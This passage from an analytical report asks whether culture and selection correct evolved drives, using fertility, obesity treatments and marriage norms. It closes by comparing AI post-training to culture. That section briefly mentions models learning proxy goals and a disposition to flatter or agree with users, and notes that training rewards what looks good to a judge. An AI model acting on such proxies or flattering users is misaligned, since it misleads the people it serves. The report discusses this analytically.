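A rough calculation shows how much this could matter among the Haredim. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave. Suppose they all went on to have 2.3 children, like other Israeli Jews, while those who stayed had 6.2. If the leavers still counted as Haredim, average fertility would be

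$$0.865 \times 6.2 + 0.135 \times 2.3 \approx 5.7$$

One generation of departures would therefore explain about half a child of the nearly four-child difference. The effect could grow over generations if those who stay pass on whatever made them stay, but that trait need not be a desire for children. A comment in *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* suggests that the Amish may be selecting for conformity and attachment to the community. Their fertility could then fall quickly if land became scarce or the law required longer schooling, because people who conform will also follow a new norm of smaller families.

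The effect of isolation is harder to measure, because people choose where to live. In Holmes County, living one kilometre closer to a village centre was associated with having 1.2% fewer children. The difference between living at the centre and living three kilometres away, the average distance, was less than a fifth of a child. Belonging to a strict church was associated with having 30% more children. Shetler and Anderson expected families with strict neighbours to have more children too, but across the whole sample they had slightly fewer. The expected pattern appeared only among younger couples who belonged to strict churches themselves. Everyone in the study lived in the same Amish settlement, so the study can't show what would happen if the settlement's barriers to the outside world disappeared.

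Faith has kept fertility high less reliably without those barriers. In the 1970s, Arab citizens of Israel, most of whom are Muslim, had higher fertility than the Haredim. Their fertility has since fallen to 2.6 children per woman, which Regev and Miletzky link to women's education and jobs. But Hutterite fertility declined despite strong barriers. A belief in large families seems to matter most, but it lasts better where members can afford to act on it and rarely meet people who live differently.

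### A different proxy

Members of these communities are trying to obey God, honour their parents and earn their neighbours' respect, not to spread their genes. Having a large family is part of that life. In the conditions the communities maintain, pursuing these proxy goals leads to many descendants, which restores an outcome that natural selection favours.

Amish churches want faithful members, and births serve that aim only if the children stay. This aim sometimes conflicts with inclusive fitness. A son who leaves the Amish and has six children elsewhere spreads his parents' genes just as well as one who stays, so someone who cared only about inclusive fitness would have no reason to shun him. Amish couples also disapprove of births outside marriage, even though these would pass on their genes.

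### What the norm costs

Haredi families bear a heavy financial burden. Cahaner and Malach put their poverty rate at 33%, compared with 14% among other Jews. Many households depend on one earner, almost always the wife, who may have to support several children and a husband who studies. Haredim receive more help from their communities in return, and about a quarter of both Haredi and other Jews say they are satisfied with their finances.

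People who don't fit the expected life can lose more. The Holmes County directory listed 365 never-married women and 185 never-married men as householders, in a society where people usually earn respect through marriage and parenthood. Those who leave may lose contact with their families and have little education to help them find work. High retention therefore doesn't show whether people stay because they value the life or because they would lose too much by leaving.

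The burden on women may also be one reason fertility is falling. Regev and Miletzky mention Haredi women's growing concern for their own physical and psychological well-being, along with housing costs and work. At least some of these women may have been having more children than they would have chosen under less pressure.

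## Will natural and cultural selection raise fertility again without policy?

At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the Amish population doubles roughly every 23 years. If a small group kept growing like that while everyone else had fewer than two children per woman, it would eventually become the majority, and average fertility would rise without government policy. Fertility could also rise, more slowly, without a separate community if people from large families in the general population tend to have large families themselves.

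Some researchers expect selection to raise fertility again within the century. Others reply that children resemble their parents too little for this to happen, and that births are falling even in the groups with the largest families.

### How closely do children follow their parents?

Researchers have compared the family sizes of parents and children since the late nineteenth century. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21, depending on the sample. Even a correlation of 0.21, when squared, means that a mother's family size accounts for only about 4% of the variation among daughters.

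A weak correlation can still matter, because large families supply more than their share of the next generation. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites a study of Danes born in 1968–69. Those with four or more siblings made up 8.8% of the cohort but had 15.1% of its babies by the end of 1994. The cohort was about 26 by then, so part of the difference may come from having children earlier rather than having more of them.

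Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, expresses the effect of one generation on the next as

$$\Delta = \beta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{E}(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the number of children each mother has, and $\beta$ is how many more children a daughter has for each extra child her mother had. $\Delta$ is the increase in the daughters' average fertility, compared with a population in which every mother contributed equally to the next generation. If mothers have two children on average, with a variance of two, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the daughters have an average of 0.1 more children.

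Vogl estimated this effect in 40 developing countries. Where the total fertility rate (TFR) had fallen below three, the effect raised it by 4% on average, or about a tenth of a child at a TFR of 2.5. But the link between mothers' and daughters' fertility was weak or negative when fertility first began to fall. Until then, richer and more skilled parents had larger families. Their better-educated daughters were among the first to have small ones, so women with many siblings could end up with fewer children than other women.

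The trend in rich countries is uncertain. Most studies have found that the link between parents' and children's family sizes stayed stable or grew stronger, but *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that it had weakened in France. The link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s, after adjusting for social and economic differences.

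### Genes or upbringing?

Vogl gives several reasons why family size might run in families. Parents pass on genes that affect fertility, teach values, and share social circumstances such as education with their children. Growing up with many siblings may itself have an effect. The reason matters in the long run because children can drop a learned norm after they leave home, whereas a genetic variant that has become common will usually stay common for a long time.

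Twins offer one way to separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins share almost all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra similarity between identical twins comes from genes. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of variation that genetic differences explain, is

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{identical} - r_{fraternal})$$

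where $r$ is the correlation between twins' family sizes. With invented correlations of 0.35 and 0.20, heritability would be 0.30, and the shared home would explain another 0.05.

Collins and Page review empirical estimates of the heritability of fertility, which mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4 in modern populations. Genes usually explained more of the variation than the home that siblings shared. Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before the country's fertility decline and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. The low early figure makes sense because selection normally removes genetic differences that affect the number of offspring. Collins and Page suggest that other genetic differences began to affect births under modern conditions. For instance, a slightly stronger wish for children might matter little when most couples have many children anyway, but a lot when they can choose.

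Heritability describes differences within one population at one time. It doesn't mean that genes set the average. Average fertility has halved in some countries far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Heritability also doesn't identify what people inherit. *Cycles of Infertility* (Falk, Madestam and Simeonova, 2026) found that fertility problems pass from parents to their biological children but not to adopted ones. That is good evidence that the ability to conceive is biologically inherited, but most of the modern decline in fertility reflects people wanting fewer children.

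### New lifestyles against selection

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modeled what happens when family size runs in families but people also copy others. Their model separates a person's preference for a low- or high-fertility lifestyle from the lifestyle they adopt. As Colleran explains, 80% of the population prefers low fertility at the start. However, people can adopt a lifestyle only if someone around them already lives that way, so fertility stays high until the first small families appear.

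The low-fertility lifestyle then spreads quickly among those who prefer it, and average fertility falls. But people who still prefer large families have more children, and most of those children share their parents' preference. The share of people with this preference grows with each generation until fertility recovers. If children inherit preferences reliably enough, the high-fertility lifestyle eventually becomes dominant.

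In a second version of the model, people have several preferences that affect fertility, children copy their parents less faithfully, and new lifestyles keep appearing. A family that resisted one low-fertility lifestyle for generations may have no resistance to the next, so selection has to start again. Kolk and colleagues conclude that fertility will rise over time unless new lifestyles continue to appear rapidly, in which case it may stay low.

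The first version therefore shows that selection could undo a single cultural change, such as the arrival of contraception. But modern societies have had many changes in quick succession, including mass schooling and women entering paid work. New habits can spread in much less than a generation, which lasts about 30 years.

### A forecast based on heritability

Collins and Page turned the argument for a recovery into a population forecast. The United Nations' model at the time assumed that, once a country had completed its demographic transition, its fertility would fluctuate around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with an equation that breeders use to predict how a trait will change:

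$$\Delta f = \frac{h^2}{g}\,(\theta - f)$$

Here $f$ is the average number of children per woman, and $\theta$ is the average number of children in the family a child belongs to. $\theta$ is larger because big families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women have two children on average, but the four children come from families with an average of 2.5. Collins and Page set heritability, $h^2$, at 0.3 and the number of five-year steps in a generation, $g$, at six.

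They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events. In that distribution, $\theta$ is always one more than $f$. Apart from random variation, fertility therefore rises by 0.05 children every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whatever its starting level. A country with 1.5 children per woman would return to 2.1 after 60 years.

| Median projection | Without heritability | With heritability |
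|---|---|---|
| World TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

This forecast put the chance that the world's population would stabilize during the century below 5%. In the forecast, world fertility kept falling at first because many countries had not finished their demographic transitions. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *How Long Will Population Fall?* puts the turning point at about 2060.

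Collins and Page acknowledge that they assumed no new lifestyles or shocks would lower fertility, but they argue that fertility could still recover if such changes had only small effects. People in rich countries already have almost complete control over births, and the families that are growing have kept having children despite that control. To hold fertility down, a new lifestyle would have to be of a different kind from those these families have already resisted.

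So far, fertility has fallen. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. But *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) reports that many countries already below replacement a decade ago have since fallen further. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted trends to 236 countries, and according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, 219 of the trends are negative and none is levelling off.

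Selection may still be pushing fertility up while cultural and economic changes push it down harder. But these declines count against the assumption that selection will soon outweigh those changes. The upward push of 0.3 children per generation is also about three times what Vogl measured, although his data come from poorer countries, where the link between parents' and children's fertility may be weaker. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, one of the two researchers behind the 2019 journal version of the forecast accepted that it is fair to ask whether fertility will return to replacement level.

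### Do high-fertility groups stay that way?

Geruso and Spears think fertility will probably stay low. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes their count of 24 countries where completed cohort fertility has ever fallen below 1.9. No later cohort in any of them has returned to 2.1.

This record is strong evidence against a quick recovery but weaker evidence against a slow one. In many of these countries, fertility has been low for only a generation or two, and selection might need several more. The countries also share many technologies and ideas, so they are not 24 independent tests.

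Selection should remove childlessness faster than any other trait, since childless people leave no direct descendants. But even its complete disappearance would not bring every country up to replacement fertility. In 12 countries, including Japan, Poland and Portugal, even people who have children average fewer than 2.1, according to Spears in *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview about *After the Spike*, his book with Geruso.

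Geruso and Spears had already answered the mathematical argument as part of a larger team. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, divide a population into high- and low-fertility types and count only women. Let $F_H$ be the number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and $p$ the share of them who also become high-fertility women. If nobody switches from low to high fertility, the high-fertility group shrinks when

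$$p \times F_H < 1$$

A group can therefore have large families and still shrink, if enough of its children go on to have small ones. The whole population can also shrink when people switch both ways between high and low fertility. In one example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80% of whom keep the trait. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. High-fertility women eventually make up about three-quarters of this population, yet it shrinks by just over 1% per generation. The fertility of mothers and daughters stays clearly correlated throughout.

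The argument's other weakness is that $F_H$ can fall. Arenberg and colleagues compared how many children successive cohorts of women had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, which have 60% of the world's births. The number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in every one of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling, and urban or rural home. Later childbearing is unlikely to explain all of this, because the older cohorts showed similar declines at later ages.

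Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who report being religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Spears gives the example of Geruso's family, French-speaking Catholics from Quebec. His grandmother's generation had perhaps nine siblings, while Geruso has one brother and one child.

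Averages for such broad groups can't rule out an exception. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Spears, pointed out that one group with a strong enough culture could be enough. Spears agreed that this is mathematically possible but thought it implausible that any group would stay together and keep having large families for centuries. The Amish have done so thus far, but Hutterite fertility halved even though nearly all Hutterite children stayed in the community.

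### An illustration with a 1% minority

Some invented numbers show how much depends on fertility and retention, the share of children who stay in the community as adults. Suppose a minority starts as 1% of the population and the majority has 1.5 children per woman. If minority women have five children each and 85% of those children stay, the ratio of minority to majority grows each generation by a factor of

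$$\frac{5 \times 0.85}{1.5} \approx 2.83$$

The minority starts at 1% of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99 with the majority. If that ratio grows 2.83-fold per generation, it reaches $2.83^4/99 \approx 0.65$ after four generations, which makes the minority about 39% of the population. With three children and 80% retention, the ratio grows only 1.6-fold per generation. The table adds a third case, with 2.5 children and 80% retention.

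| Minority's share of the population | 5 children, 85% stay | 3 children, 80% stay | 2.5 children, 80% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After 2 generations | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| After 3 generations | 19% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| After 4 generations | 39% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| After 5 generations | 65% | 9.6% | 4.1% |

These figures exclude the effect of people who leave the minority and join the majority. If leavers also had 1.5 children per woman, the share after four generations in the first case would be about 36% instead of 39%. The calculation also assumes that both groups have children at the same ages, but a minority that married earlier would grow faster.

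In the first case, average fertility passes replacement level after three generations. In the second, it takes about nine, and by then the whole population has shrunk by roughly nine-tenths. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) make the related point in *Long-term population projections* that the size at which the world's population eventually settled would depend on when fertility recovered.

In the third case, the minority's share quadruples in five generations even though the minority itself is shrinking. Only two of each woman's 2.5 children stay in the group, which is just below replacement level. The share rises because the majority is shrinking faster.

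A minority's families might also shrink, moving it from one column to another. If it had five children per woman and 85% retention for two generations, then three children and 80% retention for the next two, it would reach 17% after four generations, less than half the share in the first case. Any forecast that such a group will take over therefore depends largely on the assumption that its customs will not change.

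### Would a recovery correct anyone's drives?

In the first case, average fertility rises from about 1.5 to 2.9 in four generations, although majority women still have 1.5 children and minority women still have five. The average rises because people with small families leave fewer descendants, not because anyone has come to want more children. Natural selection, the first optimizer, therefore causes the recovery by acting on a population whose circumstances have changed.

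Culture would contribute to a rise in fertility if the growing minority were a community like the Amish, whose norms direct ordinary drives for status and approval towards raising large families. But those norms would have changed members' behaviour before the community began to spread, so its growth would not show that culture could do the same for outsiders. This is true even if children learn the norms from their parents and inherit no special genes, because the norms would still spread through members having more descendants than outsiders.

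Selection would also not necessarily make people care about their genetic fitness. Collins and Page leave open which inherited traits lead to larger families, but suggest the desire for children, physical fertility, the ability to attract a partner, and personality traits such as conscientiousness. If less conscientious people have more children because they use contraception less carefully, selection could favour carelessness as easily as the desire for children. Either trait would be a new proxy for fitness, and new technology could again stop it from leading to more births. For example, a contraceptive that lasted until someone chose to reverse it would remove most of the reproductive advantage of carelessness.

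## Has culture corrected other drives, such as appetite and male competition?

Fertility may be an unusually hard test of cultural correction, because many people don't want as many children as natural selection favours. Two other drives offer a comparison. Appetite leads many people to eat more than is good for them, and societies have tried to correct it with advice, taxes and drugs. Competition among men for mates can lead to violence, and societies may have restrained this competition with rules about marriage.

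### Advice and the sugar levy

The taste for sugar and fat that once helped people survive now contributes to obesity and type 2 diabetes. Public advice to eat less sugar has had limited success. According to *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, British adults consume more than twice the recommended amount of free sugars (mainly added sugar and the sugar in juice), and children nearly three times as much.

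Organized support for dieting and exercise does somewhat better. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026) summarize their earlier review of such programmes in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*. Participants lost 2.4 kg more than people who had less help or none, and this advantage then shrank by about 0.02 kg a month. At that rate, the small benefit would take ten years to disappear.

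Britain also tried to change the drinks themselves, through a levy on soft drinks that the government announced in March 2016 and introduced in April 2018. The levy was 24 pence a litre on drinks with more than 8 g of sugar per 100 ml and 18 pence a litre on those with 5 to 8 g. Drinks with less than 5 g were exempt. According to *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, manufacturers and importers pay the levy, and they had two years to change their recipes before it began.

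Many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* reports that 71% of the fizzy drinks in its 2014 sample had at least 8 g of sugar per 100 ml, compared with 18% in 2018. The share with 5 g or less rose from 16% to 63%. The 2018 sample included many new products, but sugar also fell when the researchers compared the same drinks over time. Two supermarket chains had planned to cut sugar before the tax was announced, so it probably sped up a change that had already begun.

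People can buy less sugar because manufacturers change their recipes or because they themselves choose different products. Suppose a family buys ten litres of a drink each month with 10 g of sugar per 100 ml, or 1,000 g of sugar. If the manufacturer cuts the sugar to 4.9 g per 100 ml, the family gets 490 g without changing its habits. Even if it then buys 11 litres, it gets only 539 g. If the family switched to a diet drink instead, its sugar would fall because of its own choice.

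Actual purchases resemble the first case, with some of the second. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* found that after the levy, households bought less sugar in soft drinks but a larger volume of drinks. It attributes the drop in sugar to new recipes and a shift towards drinks with less sugar. Some of that shift may have come from publicity rather than price, because the government ran an awareness campaign at the same time. *Supply- and demand-side drivers of the change in the sugar density* (Gressier, Frost and colleagues, 2025) notes that the policies could also change people's choices by drawing attention to how much sugar they eat.

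Manufacturers responded to the tax threshold rather than to the health aim behind it. People bought more sugar in untaxed drinks because many drinks that had been above the threshold were now just below it. The levy reduced sugar overall, but there is no sign that it weakened anyone's taste for sweetness.

### Drugs that act on appetite

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that helps people feel full, so they act on appetite more directly than advice or taxes do. In trials of two newer ones, semaglutide and tirzepatide, participants lost 15–20% of their body weight.

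The SURMOUNT-4 trial tested what happens when people stop taking tirzepatide. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* reports that participants lost an average of 20.9% of their weight over 36 weeks on the drug. Those who then switched to a placebo gained 14.0%, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5%. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference must be mostly due to stopping the drug.

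West and colleagues combined 37 studies of weight-loss drugs, with 9,341 participants in total. People who took the newer drugs lost an average of 14.7 kg, then regained about two-thirds of it (9.9 kg) in the first year after stopping. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar also worsened again. People regained weight faster after stopping the drugs than after diet and exercise programmes, even allowing for the larger initial loss.

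Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, fitted a curve to six large randomized trials:

$$R(t) = 75.3\%\,\left(1 - e^{-0.0302\,t}\right)$$

Here $R(t)$ is the share of lost weight that people have regained $t$ weeks after stopping. It reaches about 60% at 52 weeks and then flattens at about 75%, which would leave people a little lighter than when they started. West and colleagues instead project that people regain weight at a constant rate and return to their original weight within about a year and a half. The two reviews roughly agree about the first year, but few trials followed anyone for longer, so nobody yet knows which projection is right.

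Some people may be able to keep the weight off with other help after they stop taking GLP-1 drugs. Budini and colleagues reviewed a study in which patients who went onto a low-carbohydrate diet after stopping regained almost no weight. But that is only one study, and many people stop without such a plan. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* cites research in which 53.6% of patients had stopped within a year and 72.2% within two. Budini and colleagues think side effects and limited access, including insurance rules, are the likely reasons.

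### Is national obesity falling?

American obesity may have started to fall. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults with obesity peaked at 39.9% in 2022 and had dropped to 36.4% by 2026, according to Semafor's *GLP-1 use reaches new high in US* (2026). Over the last two years of that period, the share taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss rose from 3% to 11%. Witters (2026), in *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*, reports that 15% of adults had tried them. (These are Gallup's July figures, and it updated its report in September.)

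The drugs could plausibly explain much of the fall. Obesity means a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, and about a third of current users would need to have moved below 30 to account for a drop of 3.5 percentage points. Participants in the trials that Budini and colleagues analysed started with an average BMI of about 38. Losing 15–20% of their weight would bring that average to between 30 and 32, so many users would move below 30, though many would not. Fortune (2025) reports that women used the drugs more than men in Gallup's 2025 survey and had a slightly larger fall in obesity. This doesn't prove that the drugs were the cause, because diets or the people answering the poll may also have changed.

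Other data do not yet confirm the decline. *Obesity hit 40% of US adults as the GLP-1 era began* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes a study that found obesity still rising through 2023, a year after the peak in Gallup's data. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also exaggerated the speed of the fall when he said that obesity had dropped by 3% in the last year. In *Kennedy Distorts Stat in Celebrating Obesity Drop*, Cuno-Booth (2026) points out that the drop took several years and began before the current administration.

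### Marriage rules and male competition

About 85% of the societies that anthropologists have recorded allow polygyny, in which a man has more than one wife. Monogamy nevertheless spread to most rich countries, where powerful men could afford many wives. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) argue that it spread because it helped societies compete with each other. In their account, monogamy reduced conflict between men, and societies with less conflict prospered and attracted imitators.

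They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical group of 20 men and 20 women. The 12 men of highest status each marry one woman. The top five then take a second wife, the top two a third and the top man a fourth. All 20 women are now married, which leaves eight men, or 40%, with no one to marry. These men have little to lose, so they may take risks such as theft or violence to gain status or sex. Under monogamy, every man could marry, and richer men would have more reason to invest in their children because they couldn't use their wealth to gain more wives.

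The evidence that marriage itself reduces crime is fairly good. One study followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until they were 70 and compared each man's married and unmarried years. Men were 35% less likely to commit crimes while married, and about half as likely to commit property or violent crimes. This comparison rules out lasting differences in character as the explanation, but some men may marry just when they are settling down anyway. A study of Nebraska prisoners found a similar effect for marriage but none for living with a girlfriend.

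Henrich and colleagues also cite research from China, where provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times and so had different surpluses of men. A rise of 0.01 in the ratio of men to women was associated with 3% more property and violent crime.

On investment in children, they cite a study of 22 African countries in which children in polygynous families were 24.4% more likely to die than those in monogamous ones. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that monogamy makes fathers invest more. They also compare rich and poor men among nineteenth-century Mormons in the United States. Among poor men, 6.9 children per wife survived to age 15, compared with 5.5 among rich men, who had more than ten times as much wealth.

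But the rich men had an average of 3.2 wives and the poor men 1.4. Multiplying wives by surviving children per wife gives roughly 18 surviving children for a rich man and 10 for a poor one. Polygyny therefore served the rich men well by the standard of inclusive fitness. Monogamy may have improved the lives of children and poorer men, but by restraining behaviour that spread rich men's genes.

### Did polygyny leave men unmarried?

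*High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out* (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2025) challenges the assumption that there are equal numbers of possible husbands and wives. With 40 men and 50 women, ten men can marry two women each and the other 30 can marry one each. This kind of imbalance can arise when men marry younger women in a growing population. If the population grows by 2% a year and husbands are ten years older than their wives, the wives' generation was about 22% larger at birth than the husbands'.

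They then tested the assumption with 84.1 million records from 74 censuses in 30 countries. If polygyny left men without wives, regions with more polygyny should have more unmarried men in their twenties than other regions of the same country. That was clearly true in only six censuses. In 34 censuses, regions with more polygyny had fewer unmarried men. In the 1880 American census, Mormon counties with polygyny also had fewer unmarried men than other western counties.

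Gaddy and colleagues suggest that places with a lot of polygyny also have stronger norms in favour of marriage, and that these norms outweigh the shortage of women. Their results therefore don't show what would happen if such a place banned polygyny and kept its other customs. But they remove an important support for Henrich and colleagues' argument, which depends on polygyny leaving many men unmarried in real populations, not just in an example with 20 couples.

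They add that other differences between families may explain the poorer health of children in polygynous homes. *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage* notes that the evidence on conflict is also mixed. Monogamy may have spread for other reasons. Bauch and McElreath (2016), in *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*, use a simulation to argue that monogamy protected large settled groups from sexually transmitted infections, which can cause infertility.

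Marriage rules can certainly change how unequally men reproduce. The American government put legal, financial and military pressure on the Mormons until their church gave up polygyny in 1890. Henrich and colleagues report that the opportunity for sexual selection was 2.4 times as great among men as among women in 1830, but only 1.17 times as great by late in the century. Other things also changed in those decades, but a fall is what we'd expect if the pressure worked. It is much less certain that monogamy made societies safer.

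### When people come to want the rule

A man may stay faithful because he fears punishment or because he thinks cheating is wrong. In the second case he has internalized the norm, meaning he wants to follow it for its own sake. *How we learn social norms* notes that people keep following an internalized norm even when others around them break it.

*Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) models how humans could have evolved the ability to internalize norms. In its simulations, people decide whether to join in group efforts and whether to punish those who don't. At first they care only about material results, but over generations a tendency to value the norm itself can spread.

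A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect on a single decision. Someone joins a group effort if

$$b - c + P + \eta v > 0$$

where $b$ is their share of the benefit, $c$ is the cost of joining, $P$ is the punishment they expect if they don't join, $v$ is the value that the norm places on joining, and $\eta$ is how fully they have internalized it. Let $b$ be 1, $c$ be 3 and $v$ be 5. A person with $\eta = 0$ joins only if the expected punishment is greater than 2. With $\eta = 0.2$, a punishment just over 1 is enough. With $\eta = 0.5$, the person joins even when nobody is watching.

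In the simulations, internalization evolved much more easily when groups encouraged members to punish free riders. Encouraging them only to take part didn't work. Most people ended up with intermediate levels of internalization, though a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few others ignored norms completely. If real people are similar, most norms need some enforcement as well as belief.

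The model explains how people could have evolved the capacity to internalize norms, but not which norms they will internalize. Sergey Gavrilets says in *The right thing to do* (2017) that countries often fail when they borrow institutions from elsewhere, and that such models can help explain why. This may be because a government can copy a law immediately, while people may take much longer to believe in it.

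Experiments offer some support for internalization. Henrich and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which both following local norms and punishing people who broke them activated reward circuits. This fits the idea that people find following norms satisfying, but it doesn't show how long the satisfaction would last without social pressure.

Experiments on cooperation are harder to interpret because participants bring norms from outside. *The whip and the Bible* (2021) models groups that can encourage cooperation with incentives or by investing in getting members to internalize cooperative norms, and calibrates the model to experimental data. It finds that when cooperation is more valuable in ordinary life, people may need fewer incentives in the laboratory but more outside it. An experiment can therefore mislead us about how much enforcement a norm needs elsewhere.

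One drawback of internalization is that it makes people less flexible. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* explains that internalization begins in early childhood and makes norms very hard to change. A norm about family size could last for this reason, whether it favors large families or small ones.

### The four tests

The table applies the four tests from the beginning of the report to the three corrections with the largest apparent effects.

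| Test | Sugar levy | GLP-1 drugs | Monogamy norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Much less sugar in drinks, but overall sugar intake may still be too high | Large weight loss, though many users still have obesity | Men's reproduction becomes more equal, but the effect on crime is disputed |
| Motives or behaviour | Mainly changes the products | Reduces appetite during treatment | Changes behaviour and, for some people, motives |
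| Persistence | Unknown without the levy | Most lost weight returns within a year of stopping | Can last for centuries, with continued enforcement |
| The institution's own aims | Better health, while producers try to avoid tax | Better health, while drug companies want sales | Social order and religious duty, often with fewer births |

GLP-1 drugs show that changing a motive doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. They change appetite more directly than any norm does, but the old appetite returns when people stop taking them. Internalized norms may last longer because they don't require ongoing treatment and people teach them to their children. Even so, Henrich and colleagues say that marriage norms can't entirely override the psychology of mating, as infidelity and prostitution show, and that modern states still struggle to suppress polygynous communities.

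### Does it help if people share the aim?

People who take a weight-loss drug usually want to be healthier or thinner, but they also want to eat. The drug weakens their desire to eat so that they can satisfy the other desire. Someone who wants no more children has no similar competing desire that a pronatalist policy could help satisfy. This may help explain why cash incentives for births have had modest effects while voluntary obesity treatment has spread quickly.

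Sharing the aim isn't enough, however. Many people who receive diet advice already want to lose weight and still don't lose much. A shared aim also isn't always necessary. The sugar levy changed recipes whether or not anyone wanted to eat less sugar, and the American government forced the Mormon church to stop approving polygyny. A shared aim matters most when a correction depends on people continuing to cooperate, as with a daily diet or a weekly injection. Raising a child requires far more cooperation than either, and for much longer.

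Culture can also create the shared aim, as religious norms about family size do when children grow up wanting to follow them. But societies rarely teach a norm for the sake of inclusive fitness. Obesity does much of its damage in middle and old age, after most people have had their children, so treating it mainly serves people's own wish for a longer and healthier life. Monogamy may even reduce births. Henrich and colleagues cite an average fertility of 6.78 children per woman in countries where polygyny is common and 4.62 in other tropical countries where monogamy is the rule. The monogamous countries are also richer, which probably accounts for part of the difference, but Henrich and colleagues expect monogamy to lower fertility in any case, because women marry later and have more say in how many children to have.

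## Is post-training of an AI system like culture acting on evolved drives?

AI developers usually first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, which gives it knowledge, skills and habits. They then shape its behavior with further training, called post-training. Culture may act on evolved drives in a similar way. If the two cases are alike in the relevant ways, and only then, human history might suggest what post-training can achieve.

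### Matching the parts

| Part | Humans | AI model | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First optimizer | Natural selection | Earlier training | Selection still acts on people, but earlier training is normally over |
| Target | Inclusive fitness | Predicting text, or earning reward on training tasks | Developers often want something else from the finished model |
| Drives | Desires for sex, status, food and the care of infants | Learned dispositions, such as agreeing with the user | Nobody has a reliable list of a model's dispositions |
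| Second layer | Culture and institutions | Post-training | Post-training alters the model itself |
| New conditions | Contraception, long education, wealth | Deployment on unfamiliar tasks | Developers can partly control where a model works |

The comparison is weakest in what each process aims for. A pronatalist government wants births, which natural selection also favoured, but developers don't use post-training to make a model better at predicting text, which pretraining rewarded. The comparison fits best when earlier training already rewarded the intended goal but the model learned a proxy, as the CoinRun agent did.

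Steven Byrnes draws the analogy differently in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He compares the human genome to the code developers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to all of a model's training. Post-training then resembles the later part of an upbringing. If he is right, evidence about norms children learn at home is more relevant to AI than evidence about payments to adults.

### How post-training works

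One common method is learning from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score, $r$. They usually assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores two points more than B, for example, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

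$$p_{new}(y) \propto p_{old}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a frank answer 10% of the time and a flattering one 90% of the time, and the frank answer scores two points more. With $\beta = 1$, the frank answer becomes 45% likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, it becomes 86% likely. An answer that the old model would never give keeps a probability of zero. In this respect post-training resembles a norm that directs existing drives, though real training only approximates the formula.

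Developers can also train a model on written principles. The model criticizes its own answers against the principles and rewrites them, and the developers train it on the improved versions. A model can then use the principles to compare answers in place of people. Both methods reward what looks good to a judge, so their results depend on how much the judge notices.

### Which differences help developers?

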